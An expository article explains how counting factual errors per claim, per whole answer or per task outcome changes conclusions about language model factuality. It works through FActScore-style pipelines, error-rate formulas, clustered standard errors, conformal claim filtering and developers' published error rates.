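# How the unit of analysis changes conclusions in factuality evaluation

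## What a factuality score counts

A factuality evaluation measures how factually accurate a language model's text is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can put a true statement and a false one in the same sentence. The unit of analysis can be the claim, the response or the task. At the claim level, an evaluator splits each answer into single checkable statements, which some papers call "atomic facts" or "subclaims", and reports the share that are false. At the response level, the evaluator reports the share of whole answers that contain an error. At the task level, the evaluator ignores the text and checks whether the person who used the answer reached the right result. The same model can look good at one level and poor at another.

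### True to the world, or true to a document

Before counting errors, an evaluator has to decide what an error is. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, separates research on whether an answer agrees with general knowledge of the world from research on whether it stays within a supplied document or image. Researchers usually call the second property faithfulness. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts the Eiffel Tower in London, which is wrong about the world, and a model that adds unsupported claims to a summary, which is unfaithful to its source. The added claims may well be true, and a summary that repeats a mistake from its source is false even though it is faithful.

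People often use "hallucination" for both failures. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for reserving "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge and "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the user's input or the training data.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two rules for grading an answer against a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under the truth rule, an answer fails only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood, such as a wrong date or name. A bare correct answer passes under both rules, and a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail attached fails under both. A correct answer that adds something true that the reference does not mention fails under the faithfulness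 rule but passes under the truth rule.

Such answers are common enough to dominate a score. The same team had a person label 900 answers for truth and then asked several language models to grade them. With an instruction written in the style of the faithfulness rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers that the human annotator had passed. With an instruction based on the truth rule, it wrongly flagged 76 but missed more real errors, 47 instead of 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 wrongly flagged answers to 54, so graders evidently differ in how they apply a loosely worded criterion. Splitting answers into claims does not remove the ambiguity, as Valjakka and colleagues point out. The evaluator then faces the same choice for every claim.

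### From an answer to a percentage

Most claim-level scoring today follows a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out for biographies in *FActScore*. They asked three systems to write short biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They wanted a score that gave partial credit. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A rule that required complete support would have given zero both to a text with two thirds of its claims supported and to a text with one tenth supported.

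The procedure begins with decomposition, which splits an answer into separate claims. A language model lists the statements in each sentence. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight claims, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Human annotators then corrected the lists, splitting the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. There is no single right way to split an answer. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on the same biographies and found that the score depends on the method used.

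Next, each claim needs to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "She has appeared in ASAP" without knowing who "she" is. Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that a grader can understand and check it without the surrounding text. The original FActScore had no separate step for this. Its automated version searched only the Wikipedia page of the person being described, which must have settled many of the pronouns, yet 7% of a small sample of its grading errors came from claims that depended on context. *TriQua* (2026) describes the loss of context as a primary challenge for the whole approach and lists five later methods that extended FActScore to deal with this and related problems. Two of them are SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE has one stage that resolves vague references and another that checks relevance, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Do Factuality Methods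 Make LLMs More Factual?*. VeriScore takes neighbouring sentences into account while it extracts the claims, so it doesn't have to rewrite them afterwards. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 machine-split claims and still found 13, or 3.2%, that a reader could not interpret without the original text.

The third step is to retrieve evidence. FActScore's automated version fetched five passages from Wikipedia for each claim, and many newer systems search the web. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts, Min and colleagues attributed 70% to retrieved passages that contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. Negative facts are especially hard to check, because showing that an actor was never in a certain film can mean reading the whole page.

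A grader, either a person or a model, then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. The label depends on the chosen source. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three. An unsupported claim is therefore not always false, and an evaluator who counts every unsupported claim as false will overstate the claim-level error rate, which is the number of false claims divided by the number of claims checked.

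The last step is an average. For one answer *y* and one knowledge source, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

and a model's FActScore is the mean of *f(y)* over all the prompts that it answers. This quantity is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, with about 35 claims per biography, a figure that says little about current models. The method has outlasted it. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use a pipeline whose stages bear the names Atomizer, Reviser, Retriever and Evaluator, and compute precision by the same formula.

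Every claim has equal weight in the score, so a wrong dosage would lower a medical answer's score no more than a wrong middle initial would. The score is averaged over answers, so a biography with three claims counts as much as one with forty. Questions the model declines to answer are excluded. ChatGPT declined for 14% of the people, which Min and colleagues say presumably helped its score. Amatya and colleagues found that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore also count supported claims that are irrelevant to the question, and that filtering these out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that answered at length.

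The fraction does not count missing facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It covers her exclusion from the succession but not how she got back into it and became queen. Detecting such omissions requires measuring factual recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that appear in it.

### Whole answers and outcomes

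Evaluators can also apply a stricter rule, using verdicts on single claims to pass or fail the whole answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests faithfulness to a supplied document, counts an answer as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that fail. Some evaluators fail an answer only for a major error.

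The rule can be severe. In one image test from the suite by Cheng and colleagues, models had to describe a mural by the artist Kay Rosen. One model's answer covered all four facts that human annotators had marked as essential, but it failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black.

A strict rule about errors also rewards answers that say very little, so test designers have had to guard against this. FACTS Grounding disqualifies answers that avoid the user's request. The image test requires an answer to cover the essential facts and contradict no known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions in 58.8% of its answers and covered the essentials in 67.7%, but did both in only 46.9%. A published response-level "accuracy" can therefore be the share of answers without errors, or the share that are both free of errors and complete to some degree.

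Claim-level and response-level scores are identical on tests where each reply contains a single claim. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have "a single, indisputable answer". A typical question, from the cleaned-up set of 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. A reply that consists of one date contains one claim, so the fraction *f(y)* is either 1 or 0, and its average over many questions is the share of replies that are right. A claim-level error rate of 30% is then also a response-level error rate of 30%, provided that both treat abstentions the same way.

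This holds only when models answer just the question asked, and Haas and colleagues observed that modern systems tend to add more than the question requires. Asked who governed Assam during a stretch of 1949, one model gave the right name but also added the dates of the governor's term. The reply then contained several claims, and the dates could be wrong even though the name was right. When the researchers ran the automated grader ten times, its verdicts on this reply were among the most variable.

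A task-level score records whether the person or system using an answer reached the right result or decision. Researchers on text generation have long called this extrinsic evaluation. *Evaluating NLG systems* (van Miltenburg, 2023) contrasts it with intrinsic evaluation, which assesses a system's output in isolation. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes an early case, a 1999 experiment in which people followed computer-written instructions and the researcher counted their mistakes. Extrinsic evaluation is still less common in natural language processing than in human-computer interaction. *SPHERE* (2025), which reviewed papers on systems that people and AI operate together, found it in 10 of 18 papers from the first field and 20 of 21 from the second. Only two of the reviewed papers put a system into real use and observed what its users did.

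### A traveller and two answers

A hypothetical case shows how the three scores can differ. A traveller asks a chatbot what she needs to enter a certain country and mentions that she will change planes on the way. Answer A contains ten claims about visas, fees, vaccinations and so on. Nine are true. The tenth is that her passport must be valid for three months after arrival, but the country requires six. Answer B contains ten claims, all true, but omits the transit visa she needs for the airport where she changes planes.

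| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Score by claim | 90% | 100% |
| Score by response | Fails | Passes |
| Result for the traveller | The airline may refuse to board her | The airline refuses to board her |

Answer B does better on both of the scores that come from checking its text, but it is certain to keep her at home. Answer A's mistake will cause her trouble if her passport has four months left, but she will never notice it if the passport has eight years left. Checking the ten claims can't show which is the case, because they don't include her passport's expiry date.

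Both kinds of failure have happened. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a man who missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him that he needed no visa. NDTV's *Influencer Couple Misses Dream Vacation Flight After Following ChatGPT Advice*, a news story about two Spaniards bound for Puerto Rico, describes the second kind. One of them said ChatGPT had told them that they needed no visa. That was true, but they could not board without an ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires of visa-free visitors. Two anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they show that the invented case is realistic.

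Each unit suits a different purpose. Claim-level scoring is best for locating errors, which is what a developer or an editor needs. In Answer A, it flags only the sentence about passports among the ten claims. A response-level score is more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on an answer as it stands. A claim-level score of 90% doesn't help her much, since she doesn't know which of the ten claims is wrong. Only the task-level score is suitable for judging consequences, but it is poor for diagnosis because a refusal at the check-in desk looks the same whether the cause was a false claim or a missing one.

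How far the scores diverge outside invented examples can be partly calculated and partly measured, using developers' published figures and experiments that re-score the same text in different ways. Tests built from true but misleading statements, along with measures of omission, reveal errors that claim checks miss. Expert ratings of severity provide some evidence about harm, and studies of people who used the answers provide more direct evidence.

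## How claim error rates and response error rates are related

If a model gets 1% of its claims wrong, the share of its answers that contain an error depends on how many claims each answer contains and on whether the false claims are concentrated in a few answers or spread across many.

### Independent errors

In the simplest case, every answer has *n* claims, each claim has the same probability *p* of being false, and errors are independent, so that one false claim makes the others no more likely to be false. An answer is free of errors only if all *n* of its claims are true. The probability of that is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the response-level error rate *R* is

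$$R = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a claim error rate of 1% and 10 claims per answer, 0.99 to the power of 10 is 0.904. About 90.4% of answers are then free of errors and 9.6% contain at least one. Longer answers raise *R* quickly:

| Claim error rate | *R* with 10 claims | *R* with 40 claims | *R* with 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 87.1% | 99.4% |

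Which of two models ranks better can therefore depend on which error rate is used. A terse model with a claim error rate of 1% and 10 claims per answer has errors in 9.6% of its answers, while a wordier model with a claim error rate of 0.5% and 40 claims per answer has errors in 18.2%. When *np*, the average number of false claims per answer, is small, *R* is close to it. Here *np* is 0.1 for the terse model and 0.2 for the wordier one. To match the terse model's 9.6%, the wordier model would need a claim error rate of 0.25%.

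This doesn't make the wordier model worse. Its average answer contains 39.8 true claims and 0.2 false ones, compared with 9.9 true and 0.1 false for the terse model. A reader who can check each claim might well prefer the longer answer.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as answers grow, but for at least one model it did not. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Factual precision was about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. They attribute most of the decline to the model exhausting its most reliable knowledge and then using less certain facts. In that case, a longer answer is more likely to contain an error both because it has more claims and because each claim is more likely to be false.

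### Errors that fall together

If errors are not independent, the claim error rate *p* and the number of claims per answer *n* no longer determine the response error rate *R*, but they still limit it. In 100 answers of 20 claims each, a claim error rate of 5% means that 100 of the 2,000 claims are false. *R* is lowest, at 5%, when the false claims fill five whole answers, and highest, at 100%, when every answer contains exactly one. With independent errors, *R* is 64%.

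The general bounds follow from the same count. A faulty answer contains at least one false claim, so there can't be more faulty answers than false claims, which means that *R* is at most *np*. A faulty answer also contains at most *n* false claims, so there must be at least enough faulty answers to hold them all, which means that *R* is at least *p*. Since *R* can't exceed 100% either,

$$p \le R \le \min(1, np)$$

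for answers of equal length. Dividing *np* by *R* gives the average number of false claims in a faulty answer. In the example it is 20 when errors fill whole answers, 1.6 when they are independent and 1 when they are spread evenly.

The bounds also give a range for *p* when *R* is known. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test in which a developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported failures on 4 prompts, or 1.2%. Users receive single responses, but the developer did not publish the failure rate per response. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses failed, the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

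### Pooling claims or averaging answers

Because answers differ in length, "the claim error rate" can refer to two different numbers. An evaluator can pool the claims from all answers and calculate the share that are false, which weights every claim equally and so gives long answers more influence. Alternatively, the evaluator can calculate each answer's error rate and average those rates. This weights every answer equally, so a claim in a short answer counts for more than a claim in a long one.

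Suppose that two models each write one answer of 5 claims and one of 45.

| | False claims in the short answer | False claims in the long answer | Pooled error rate | Average of the two answers' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 5 | 0 of 45 | 2% | 10% |
| Model B | 0 of 5 | 3 of 45 | 6% | 3.3% |

Model A is better by the pooled rate and Model B by the average. Their response error rates are both 50%.

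Two systems can rank differently depending on whether error rates are pooled over all claims or averaged over questions. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 230 financial requests and checked every claim in their answers. It counted a claim as unconfirmed if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it and a checker then either refuted it or could not verify it. Pooled over all claims, the unconfirmed rate was 3.52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a program called Pi, and 3.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in Codex. Averaged over questions, it was 2.65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.31% for Opus 5.5. FActScore averages over answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with a pooled rate.

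When answers vary in length, each bound on *R* holds for only one of the two claim error rates. *R* is at most the pooled rate multiplied by the average number of claims per answer, and at least the average of the individual answers' error rates. *R* can be lower than the pooled rate. For example, if one answer contains 45 claims, all false, and nine answers contain 5 claims each, all true, the pooled rate is 50%, but only 10% of answers contain an error.

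### Counting only major errors

An evaluator who fails an answer only for a major error lowers *R*, but not by the same factor for every model. Suppose again that a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, with 20 independent claims per answer, and that one error in ten is major. Then 0.5% of its claims contain major errors, and *R* falls from 64% to 9.5%. If another model gets only 2% of its claims wrong, but half of its errors are major, *R* falls from 33% to 18%. The second model has the lower *R* when every error counts, so counting only major errors reverses the ranking.

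Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report a similar change in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, although their stricter test is based on contradiction rather than importance. They tested eight systems that retrieve passages of law before answering. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a system built on GPT-5 had an unsupported or contradicted claim in 36.2% of its answers, the second-highest rate of the eight. When they counted only contradicted claims, its rate was 5.3%, the lowest of the eight. However, the two figures can't come from one consistent set of verdicts, because a few of the other systems have higher rates under the narrower definition than under the broader one.

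### Why 10,000 claims are not 10,000 samples

A claim-level evaluation of a few hundred answers can easily produce thousands of verdicts. Treating those verdicts as independent gives the wrong margin of error, because claims from the same answer are more alike than claims from different answers. They share a topic, a set of sources and often a single misunderstanding. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong.

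Zhao and colleagues found little sign that early mistakes cause later ones. They altered facts in the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. The sentences that followed had a precision of 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. Errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and errors in claims further apart were essentially uncorrelated. However, the correlation calculation compares each claim with the average for its own answer, so it leaves out differences between answers. If a model is reliable about one person and unreliable about another, its errors will be concentrated in the second biography, even if no error causes another.

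The standard remedy comes from survey research, where people in one household or school tend to resemble each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language model tests that contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. The usual standard error, the typical size of the random error in an average, assumes that all *N* scores are independent. Miller's clustered version adds a term for every pair of scores from the same group:

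$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

Here *s* with subscripts *i* and *c* is the score of item *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the overall average. If scores from the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Miller's groups consist of questions, but the same formula works for claims if each answer is treated as a group.

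For answers of equal length, the effect reduces to one number, the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

The correlation between claims in the same answer, *ρ*, is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if all the claims in an answer are always true or false together. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. With 500 answers of 20 claims each and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 10,000 claims carry as much information as about 2,080 independent ones.

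The correction can change a conclusion. If the measured claim error rate is 5%, treating the 10,000 claims as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%, while the corrected interval is 4.1% to 5.9%. Suppose a second model, tested on a separate set of 500 questions, scores 5.8%. Assuming independence, the gap between the models is 2.5 standard errors, which researchers would normally call significant. With the correction, the gap is 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

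Longer answers add little precision. If the same 500 answers had 40 claims each, the evaluator would have to check 20,000 claims, which would be worth only about 2,270 independent ones. Checking 20,000 claims from 1,000 answers of the original length would be worth about 4,170. With a *ρ* of 0.2, 500 answers can't be worth more than 2,500 independent claims, however long they are.

A *ρ* of 0.2 is not an extreme assumption. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, measured a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. Its 8,830 responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so its published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. That correlation is between whole responses, and the correlation between claims within an answer could be quite different. An evaluator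 can avoid estimating *ρ* by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions and measuring how much the score varies, as Zhou and colleagues do.

### Deleting claims until the answer is right

If long answers fail because they contain many claims, a developer can remove the doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, worked out how many to remove so that the remaining answer is entirely correct with a chosen probability. Their method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching guarantees to any model's output without knowing how the model works.

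Suppose the developer wants at least 90% of answers to be free of errors. They collect 99 answers to typical questions, split them into claims and have people label each claim. They also need a confidence score for each claim. The best-performing score in the study came from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers supported the claim.

For each of the 99 answers, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If the highest confidence score of any false claim in an answer is 0.7, the cut-off for that answer is just above 0.7. The developer then sorts the 99 cut-offs and uses the 90th lowest for all future answers, deleting every claim that scores below it. The cut-off that a new answer needs is unknown, but if the new question is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among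 all 100 cut-offs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the one the developer chose, in which case all the false claims are deleted.

With *m* labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of *α*, the developer takes the cut-off at position (*m* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This keeps the response-level error rate at or below *α*. It doesn't require errors within an answer to be independent, because the calculation treats each answer as one unit. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a looser version, which guarantees that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is correct, but found that it saved little content.

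The guarantee requires the new questions and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average, so a system that meets a 90% target overall could be right 99% of the time on famous people and far less often on obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a later extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of prompts. A small set of labelled answers adds further uncertainty. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which used 50 questions per dataset and set the cut-off on half of them, the share of correct answers varied across random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

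The answers lose content as a result. In GPT-4's biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but only around half of the claims remained. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points and the answers lost a quarter of their claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain removed about a tenth. All that remained of a biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera was a statement that the model was uncertain and a suggestion to use a search engine.

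An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the method often met high targets by returning empty answers. They propose reporting how many answers still have any content, how many of those are correct, and whether the remaining content is enough to answer the question. Neither the claim error rate nor *R* reflects this lost content, but a score such as F1@K would fall because it also gives credit for the number of supported facts.

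Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. When they set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from a smaller open model, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, most sharply in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers as well restored the guarantee, but left many more answers empty. A developer who changes the model, or whose users start asking different questions, would therefore have to label a new set of answers.

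### How errors cluster in practice

How far real errors depart from independence varies a great deal and can only be learned from data. In the study by Das and colleagues, a system that combined GPT-4 with keyword search made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 30.9% of its answers about the GDPR. Its claim error rate was 2.9% and its answers averaged 13.5 claims, so independence would predict about 33%. Most of the faulty answers in the study had just one bad claim. A system based on Mixtral, an open model, ranked worse by claim error rate, at 4.7%, but better by response error rate. It wrote only six claims per answer and had errors in 21.5% of its answers.

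In Zhou and colleagues' study of financial agents, unconfirmed claims were far from independent. GPT-5.6 Sol in Pi and Opus 5.5 in Codex both wrote about 49 claims per answer, with pooled unconfirmed rates of 3.52% and 3.18%. If unconfirmed claims occurred independently, about 80% of each agent's answers would contain at least one, but only 24.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 46.5% of Opus 5.5's did. GPT-5.6 Sol's affected answers contained about seven unconfirmed claims each, twice as many as Opus 5.5's, and a tenth of the questions accounted for 89% of GPT-5.6 Sol's unconfirmed claims. Nearly all of these were claims that the checker could not verify rather than claims it refuted, so some of the clustering may come from subjects on which evidence is hard to find.

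Counting errors also doesn't establish which ones matter. One agent in the same study wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but they had fallen by about 17%. Another, summarising a chapter of the investment book *The Intelligent Investor*, put average inflation between 1915 and 1970 at 3% instead of 2.5%. The first error could badly mislead someone deciding whether to buy the shares, while the second would hardly change a reader's understanding of the chapter.

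## What developers' reports show when they publish both rates

OpenAI has several times published both a claim error rate and a response error rate for the same model on the same prompts. These figures show how far apart the two rates can be on realistic questions, although nobody outside the company can rerun the tests. Most come from system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes with new models to describe how it tested them.

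### GPT-5 by claim and by answer

The most complete figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web. A grading model, also with web access, looked for factual errors in the answers and labeled each one minor or major. The claim error rate counts both kinds of error. The response error rate is the share of answers with at least one major error.

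Two of the four models were new. One of them, gpt-5-thinking, reasons at length before it answers and succeeded a model called o3. The other, gpt-5-main, answers quickly and succeeded GPT-4o. The values are in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, along with the average number of correct claims per answer:

| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
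|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Both new models beat their predecessors on both measures, but by a wider margin when errors were counted by answer rather than by claim. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower claim error rate and 78% fewer answers with a major error. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had a modest 26% lower claim error rate but 44% fewer answers with a major error.

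Of the two older models, o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when scored by claim and slightly worse when scored by response, though both gaps are small enough to be noise.

Part of the difference in margins comes from the length of the answers. Dividing the number of correct claims per answer by the share of claims that were correct gives an approximate total of 6.5 claims per answer for gpt-5-main and 7.8 for GPT-4o. Because gpt-5-main made fewer claims and got a smaller share of them wrong, it made about 0.63 false claims per answer, compared with 1.01 for GPT-4o. That 38% drop explains much of the gap between 26% and 44%, but users also received 13% fewer correct claims per answer. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives a 70% drop in false claims per answer. The remaining difference could mean that major errors fell faster than minor ones, or that they became more concentrated in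 a few answers.

### Fewer faulty answers than independence predicts

The estimated totals can also be used to roughly test whether errors occur independently. If they did, a claim error rate of 4.5% and 7.5 claims per answer would mean that 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers had at least one error, but OpenAI's published figure is 4.8%.

| | Estimated claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent | Published share with a major error |
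|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The last two columns count different errors, which is the most obvious reason for the gap. An answer whose only error is minor adds to the claim error rate but not to the published response rate. This difference alone could explain the figures. Assuming errors are independent, the published response rates would follow if about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, and about one in five for the other three models.

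Clustering of errors in a few answers would also lower the response rate, but it can hardly be the whole explanation here. If every error were major, gpt-5-thinking's 0.34 false claims per answer would all fall in 4.8% of its answers. Each of those answers would then contain about seven false claims, which is nearly every claim in an answer of average length. For o3, it would be about five of nine claims, which is less extreme but still high.

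Variation in length has a similar effect. ChatGPT users ask for poems and emails as well as facts, so some answers probably contain no checkable claims and others contain dozens. If half of o3's answers contained no claims and the other half contained twice the average, independent errors would appear in 45% of its answers instead of 70%. For gpt-5-thinking, the same assumption would lower the predicted share only from 29% to 25%.

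The published figures can't show how much each of these causes contributed. A claim error rate for major errors alone would show whether major errors cluster, and a response rate for errors of any size would allow a direct comparison with the claim rate. Without these figures, readers can't work out from the 4.8% how often gpt-5-thinking's answers contain any mistake, and the true rate could be several times higher.

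### How far the grader can be trusted

All these figures depend on the grading model. OpenAI checked it by having people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

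The reply is plausible, since a model that can search the web for every claim may well catch a wrong date that a human reader misses. But an agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing which claims the people judged. Suppose they judged a random sample of the answers in the test, where the grader found errors in at most 12.9% of any model's claims. Since the people and the grader disagreed on 25% of claims, at least 12% of the sample must have been claims that the grader accepted and the people rejected. That would fit poorly with a grader that finds more errors than people do. More likely, the sample contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged. In that case, the 75% doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers.

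False alarms matter because real errors are rare. Consider a grader that catches every false claim but also flags 3% of true ones. A model with 2% false claims would appear to have 4.9%, and one with 10% would appear to have 12.7%. The better model's true error rate is 80% lower, but its measured rate would be only 61% lower. False alarms affect answer-level rates more, because one is enough to fail a whole answer. This grader would have a 20% chance of marking an entirely correct answer of 7.5 claims as containing an error. OpenAI's response-level error rate is less affected, since a false alarm fails an answer only if the grader also rates it as major. But the check OpenAI describes covered only whether claims were correct, not whether people would have agreed about which errors were major.

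### When longer answers cancel the gain

In 2026 OpenAI published two comparisons in which the newer model's improvement was larger per claim than per response. Both used conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, published in March, reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and that its responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April, reported that GPT-5.5 was 23% better than GPT-5.4 by claim, but that its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributed this discrepancy to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more factual claims per response.

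OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about what improved by 23%. It wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", whereas its GPT-5.4 announcement used "less likely to be false". Taken literally, the newer phrase means that the share of correct claims was 1.23 times as high as before. Because the new share can't exceed 100%, fewer than 82% of GPT-5.4's claims would have to have been correct. If 80% had been correct, the share would have risen to 98.4% and more than nine tenths of the false claims would have disappeared. That is hard to reconcile with a 3% fall in faulty answers. OpenAI probably meant that the claim error rate fell by 23%, for example from 5% to 3.85%.

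On that reading, the explanation fits the arithmetic for rare, independent errors. If the claim error rate falls to 77% of its old value and answers contain 26% more claims, the response error rate falls to 0.77 × 1.26 = 0.97 of its old value, the reported 3% improvement. With 30% more claims, the improvement would disappear. Errors are probably not rare on prompts that users flagged, but the required increase in claims is similar. If half of GPT-5.4's answers contained an error, 24% more claims would produce the same 3% improvement.

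The GPT-5.4 figures would likewise follow if its answers contained 22% more claims than GPT-5.2's. If the two comparisons used similar prompts, the claim error rate fell by almost half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while the share of answers with an error fell by only a fifth. GPT-5.5's answers would then contain about 50% more claims than GPT-5.2's.

GPT-5.5 is an improvement for someone who checks each claim but hardly one for someone who uses whole answers unchecked, so neither figure is misleading. In the same system card, OpenAI lowers the scores of long answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because they have more chances to earn points. The card describes no corresponding correction for factuality, where long answers have more chances to contain an error.

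### From false claims to flagged errors

OpenAI has changed its headline measure several times since GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, December 2025) used a response-level rate, reporting that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. With web search, the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of about 6%. OpenAI noted that claim-level error rates are "far lower" than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims.

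OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) kept both measures used for GPT-5, the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, when it could browse, achieved a "<1% hallucination rate" in each of five areas, including law and finance, without specifying the unit. In the GPT-5 card, "hallucination rate" meant the share of claims, and it probably means the same here, since the response-level error rates for GPT-5.2 were around 6%. A lawyer who took the figure to mean that fewer than one answer in a hundred contained an error would be too optimistic. If 1% of claims were wrong and each answer made 7.5 independent claims, about 7% of answers would contain an error.

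| Model | Prompts | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Claims with any error; answers with a major error |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | The same two, with a response rate as the headline |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Flagged by users | False claims; answers with any error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Correct claims; answers with an error |
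| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Answers with any error; whether the flagged error recurs |
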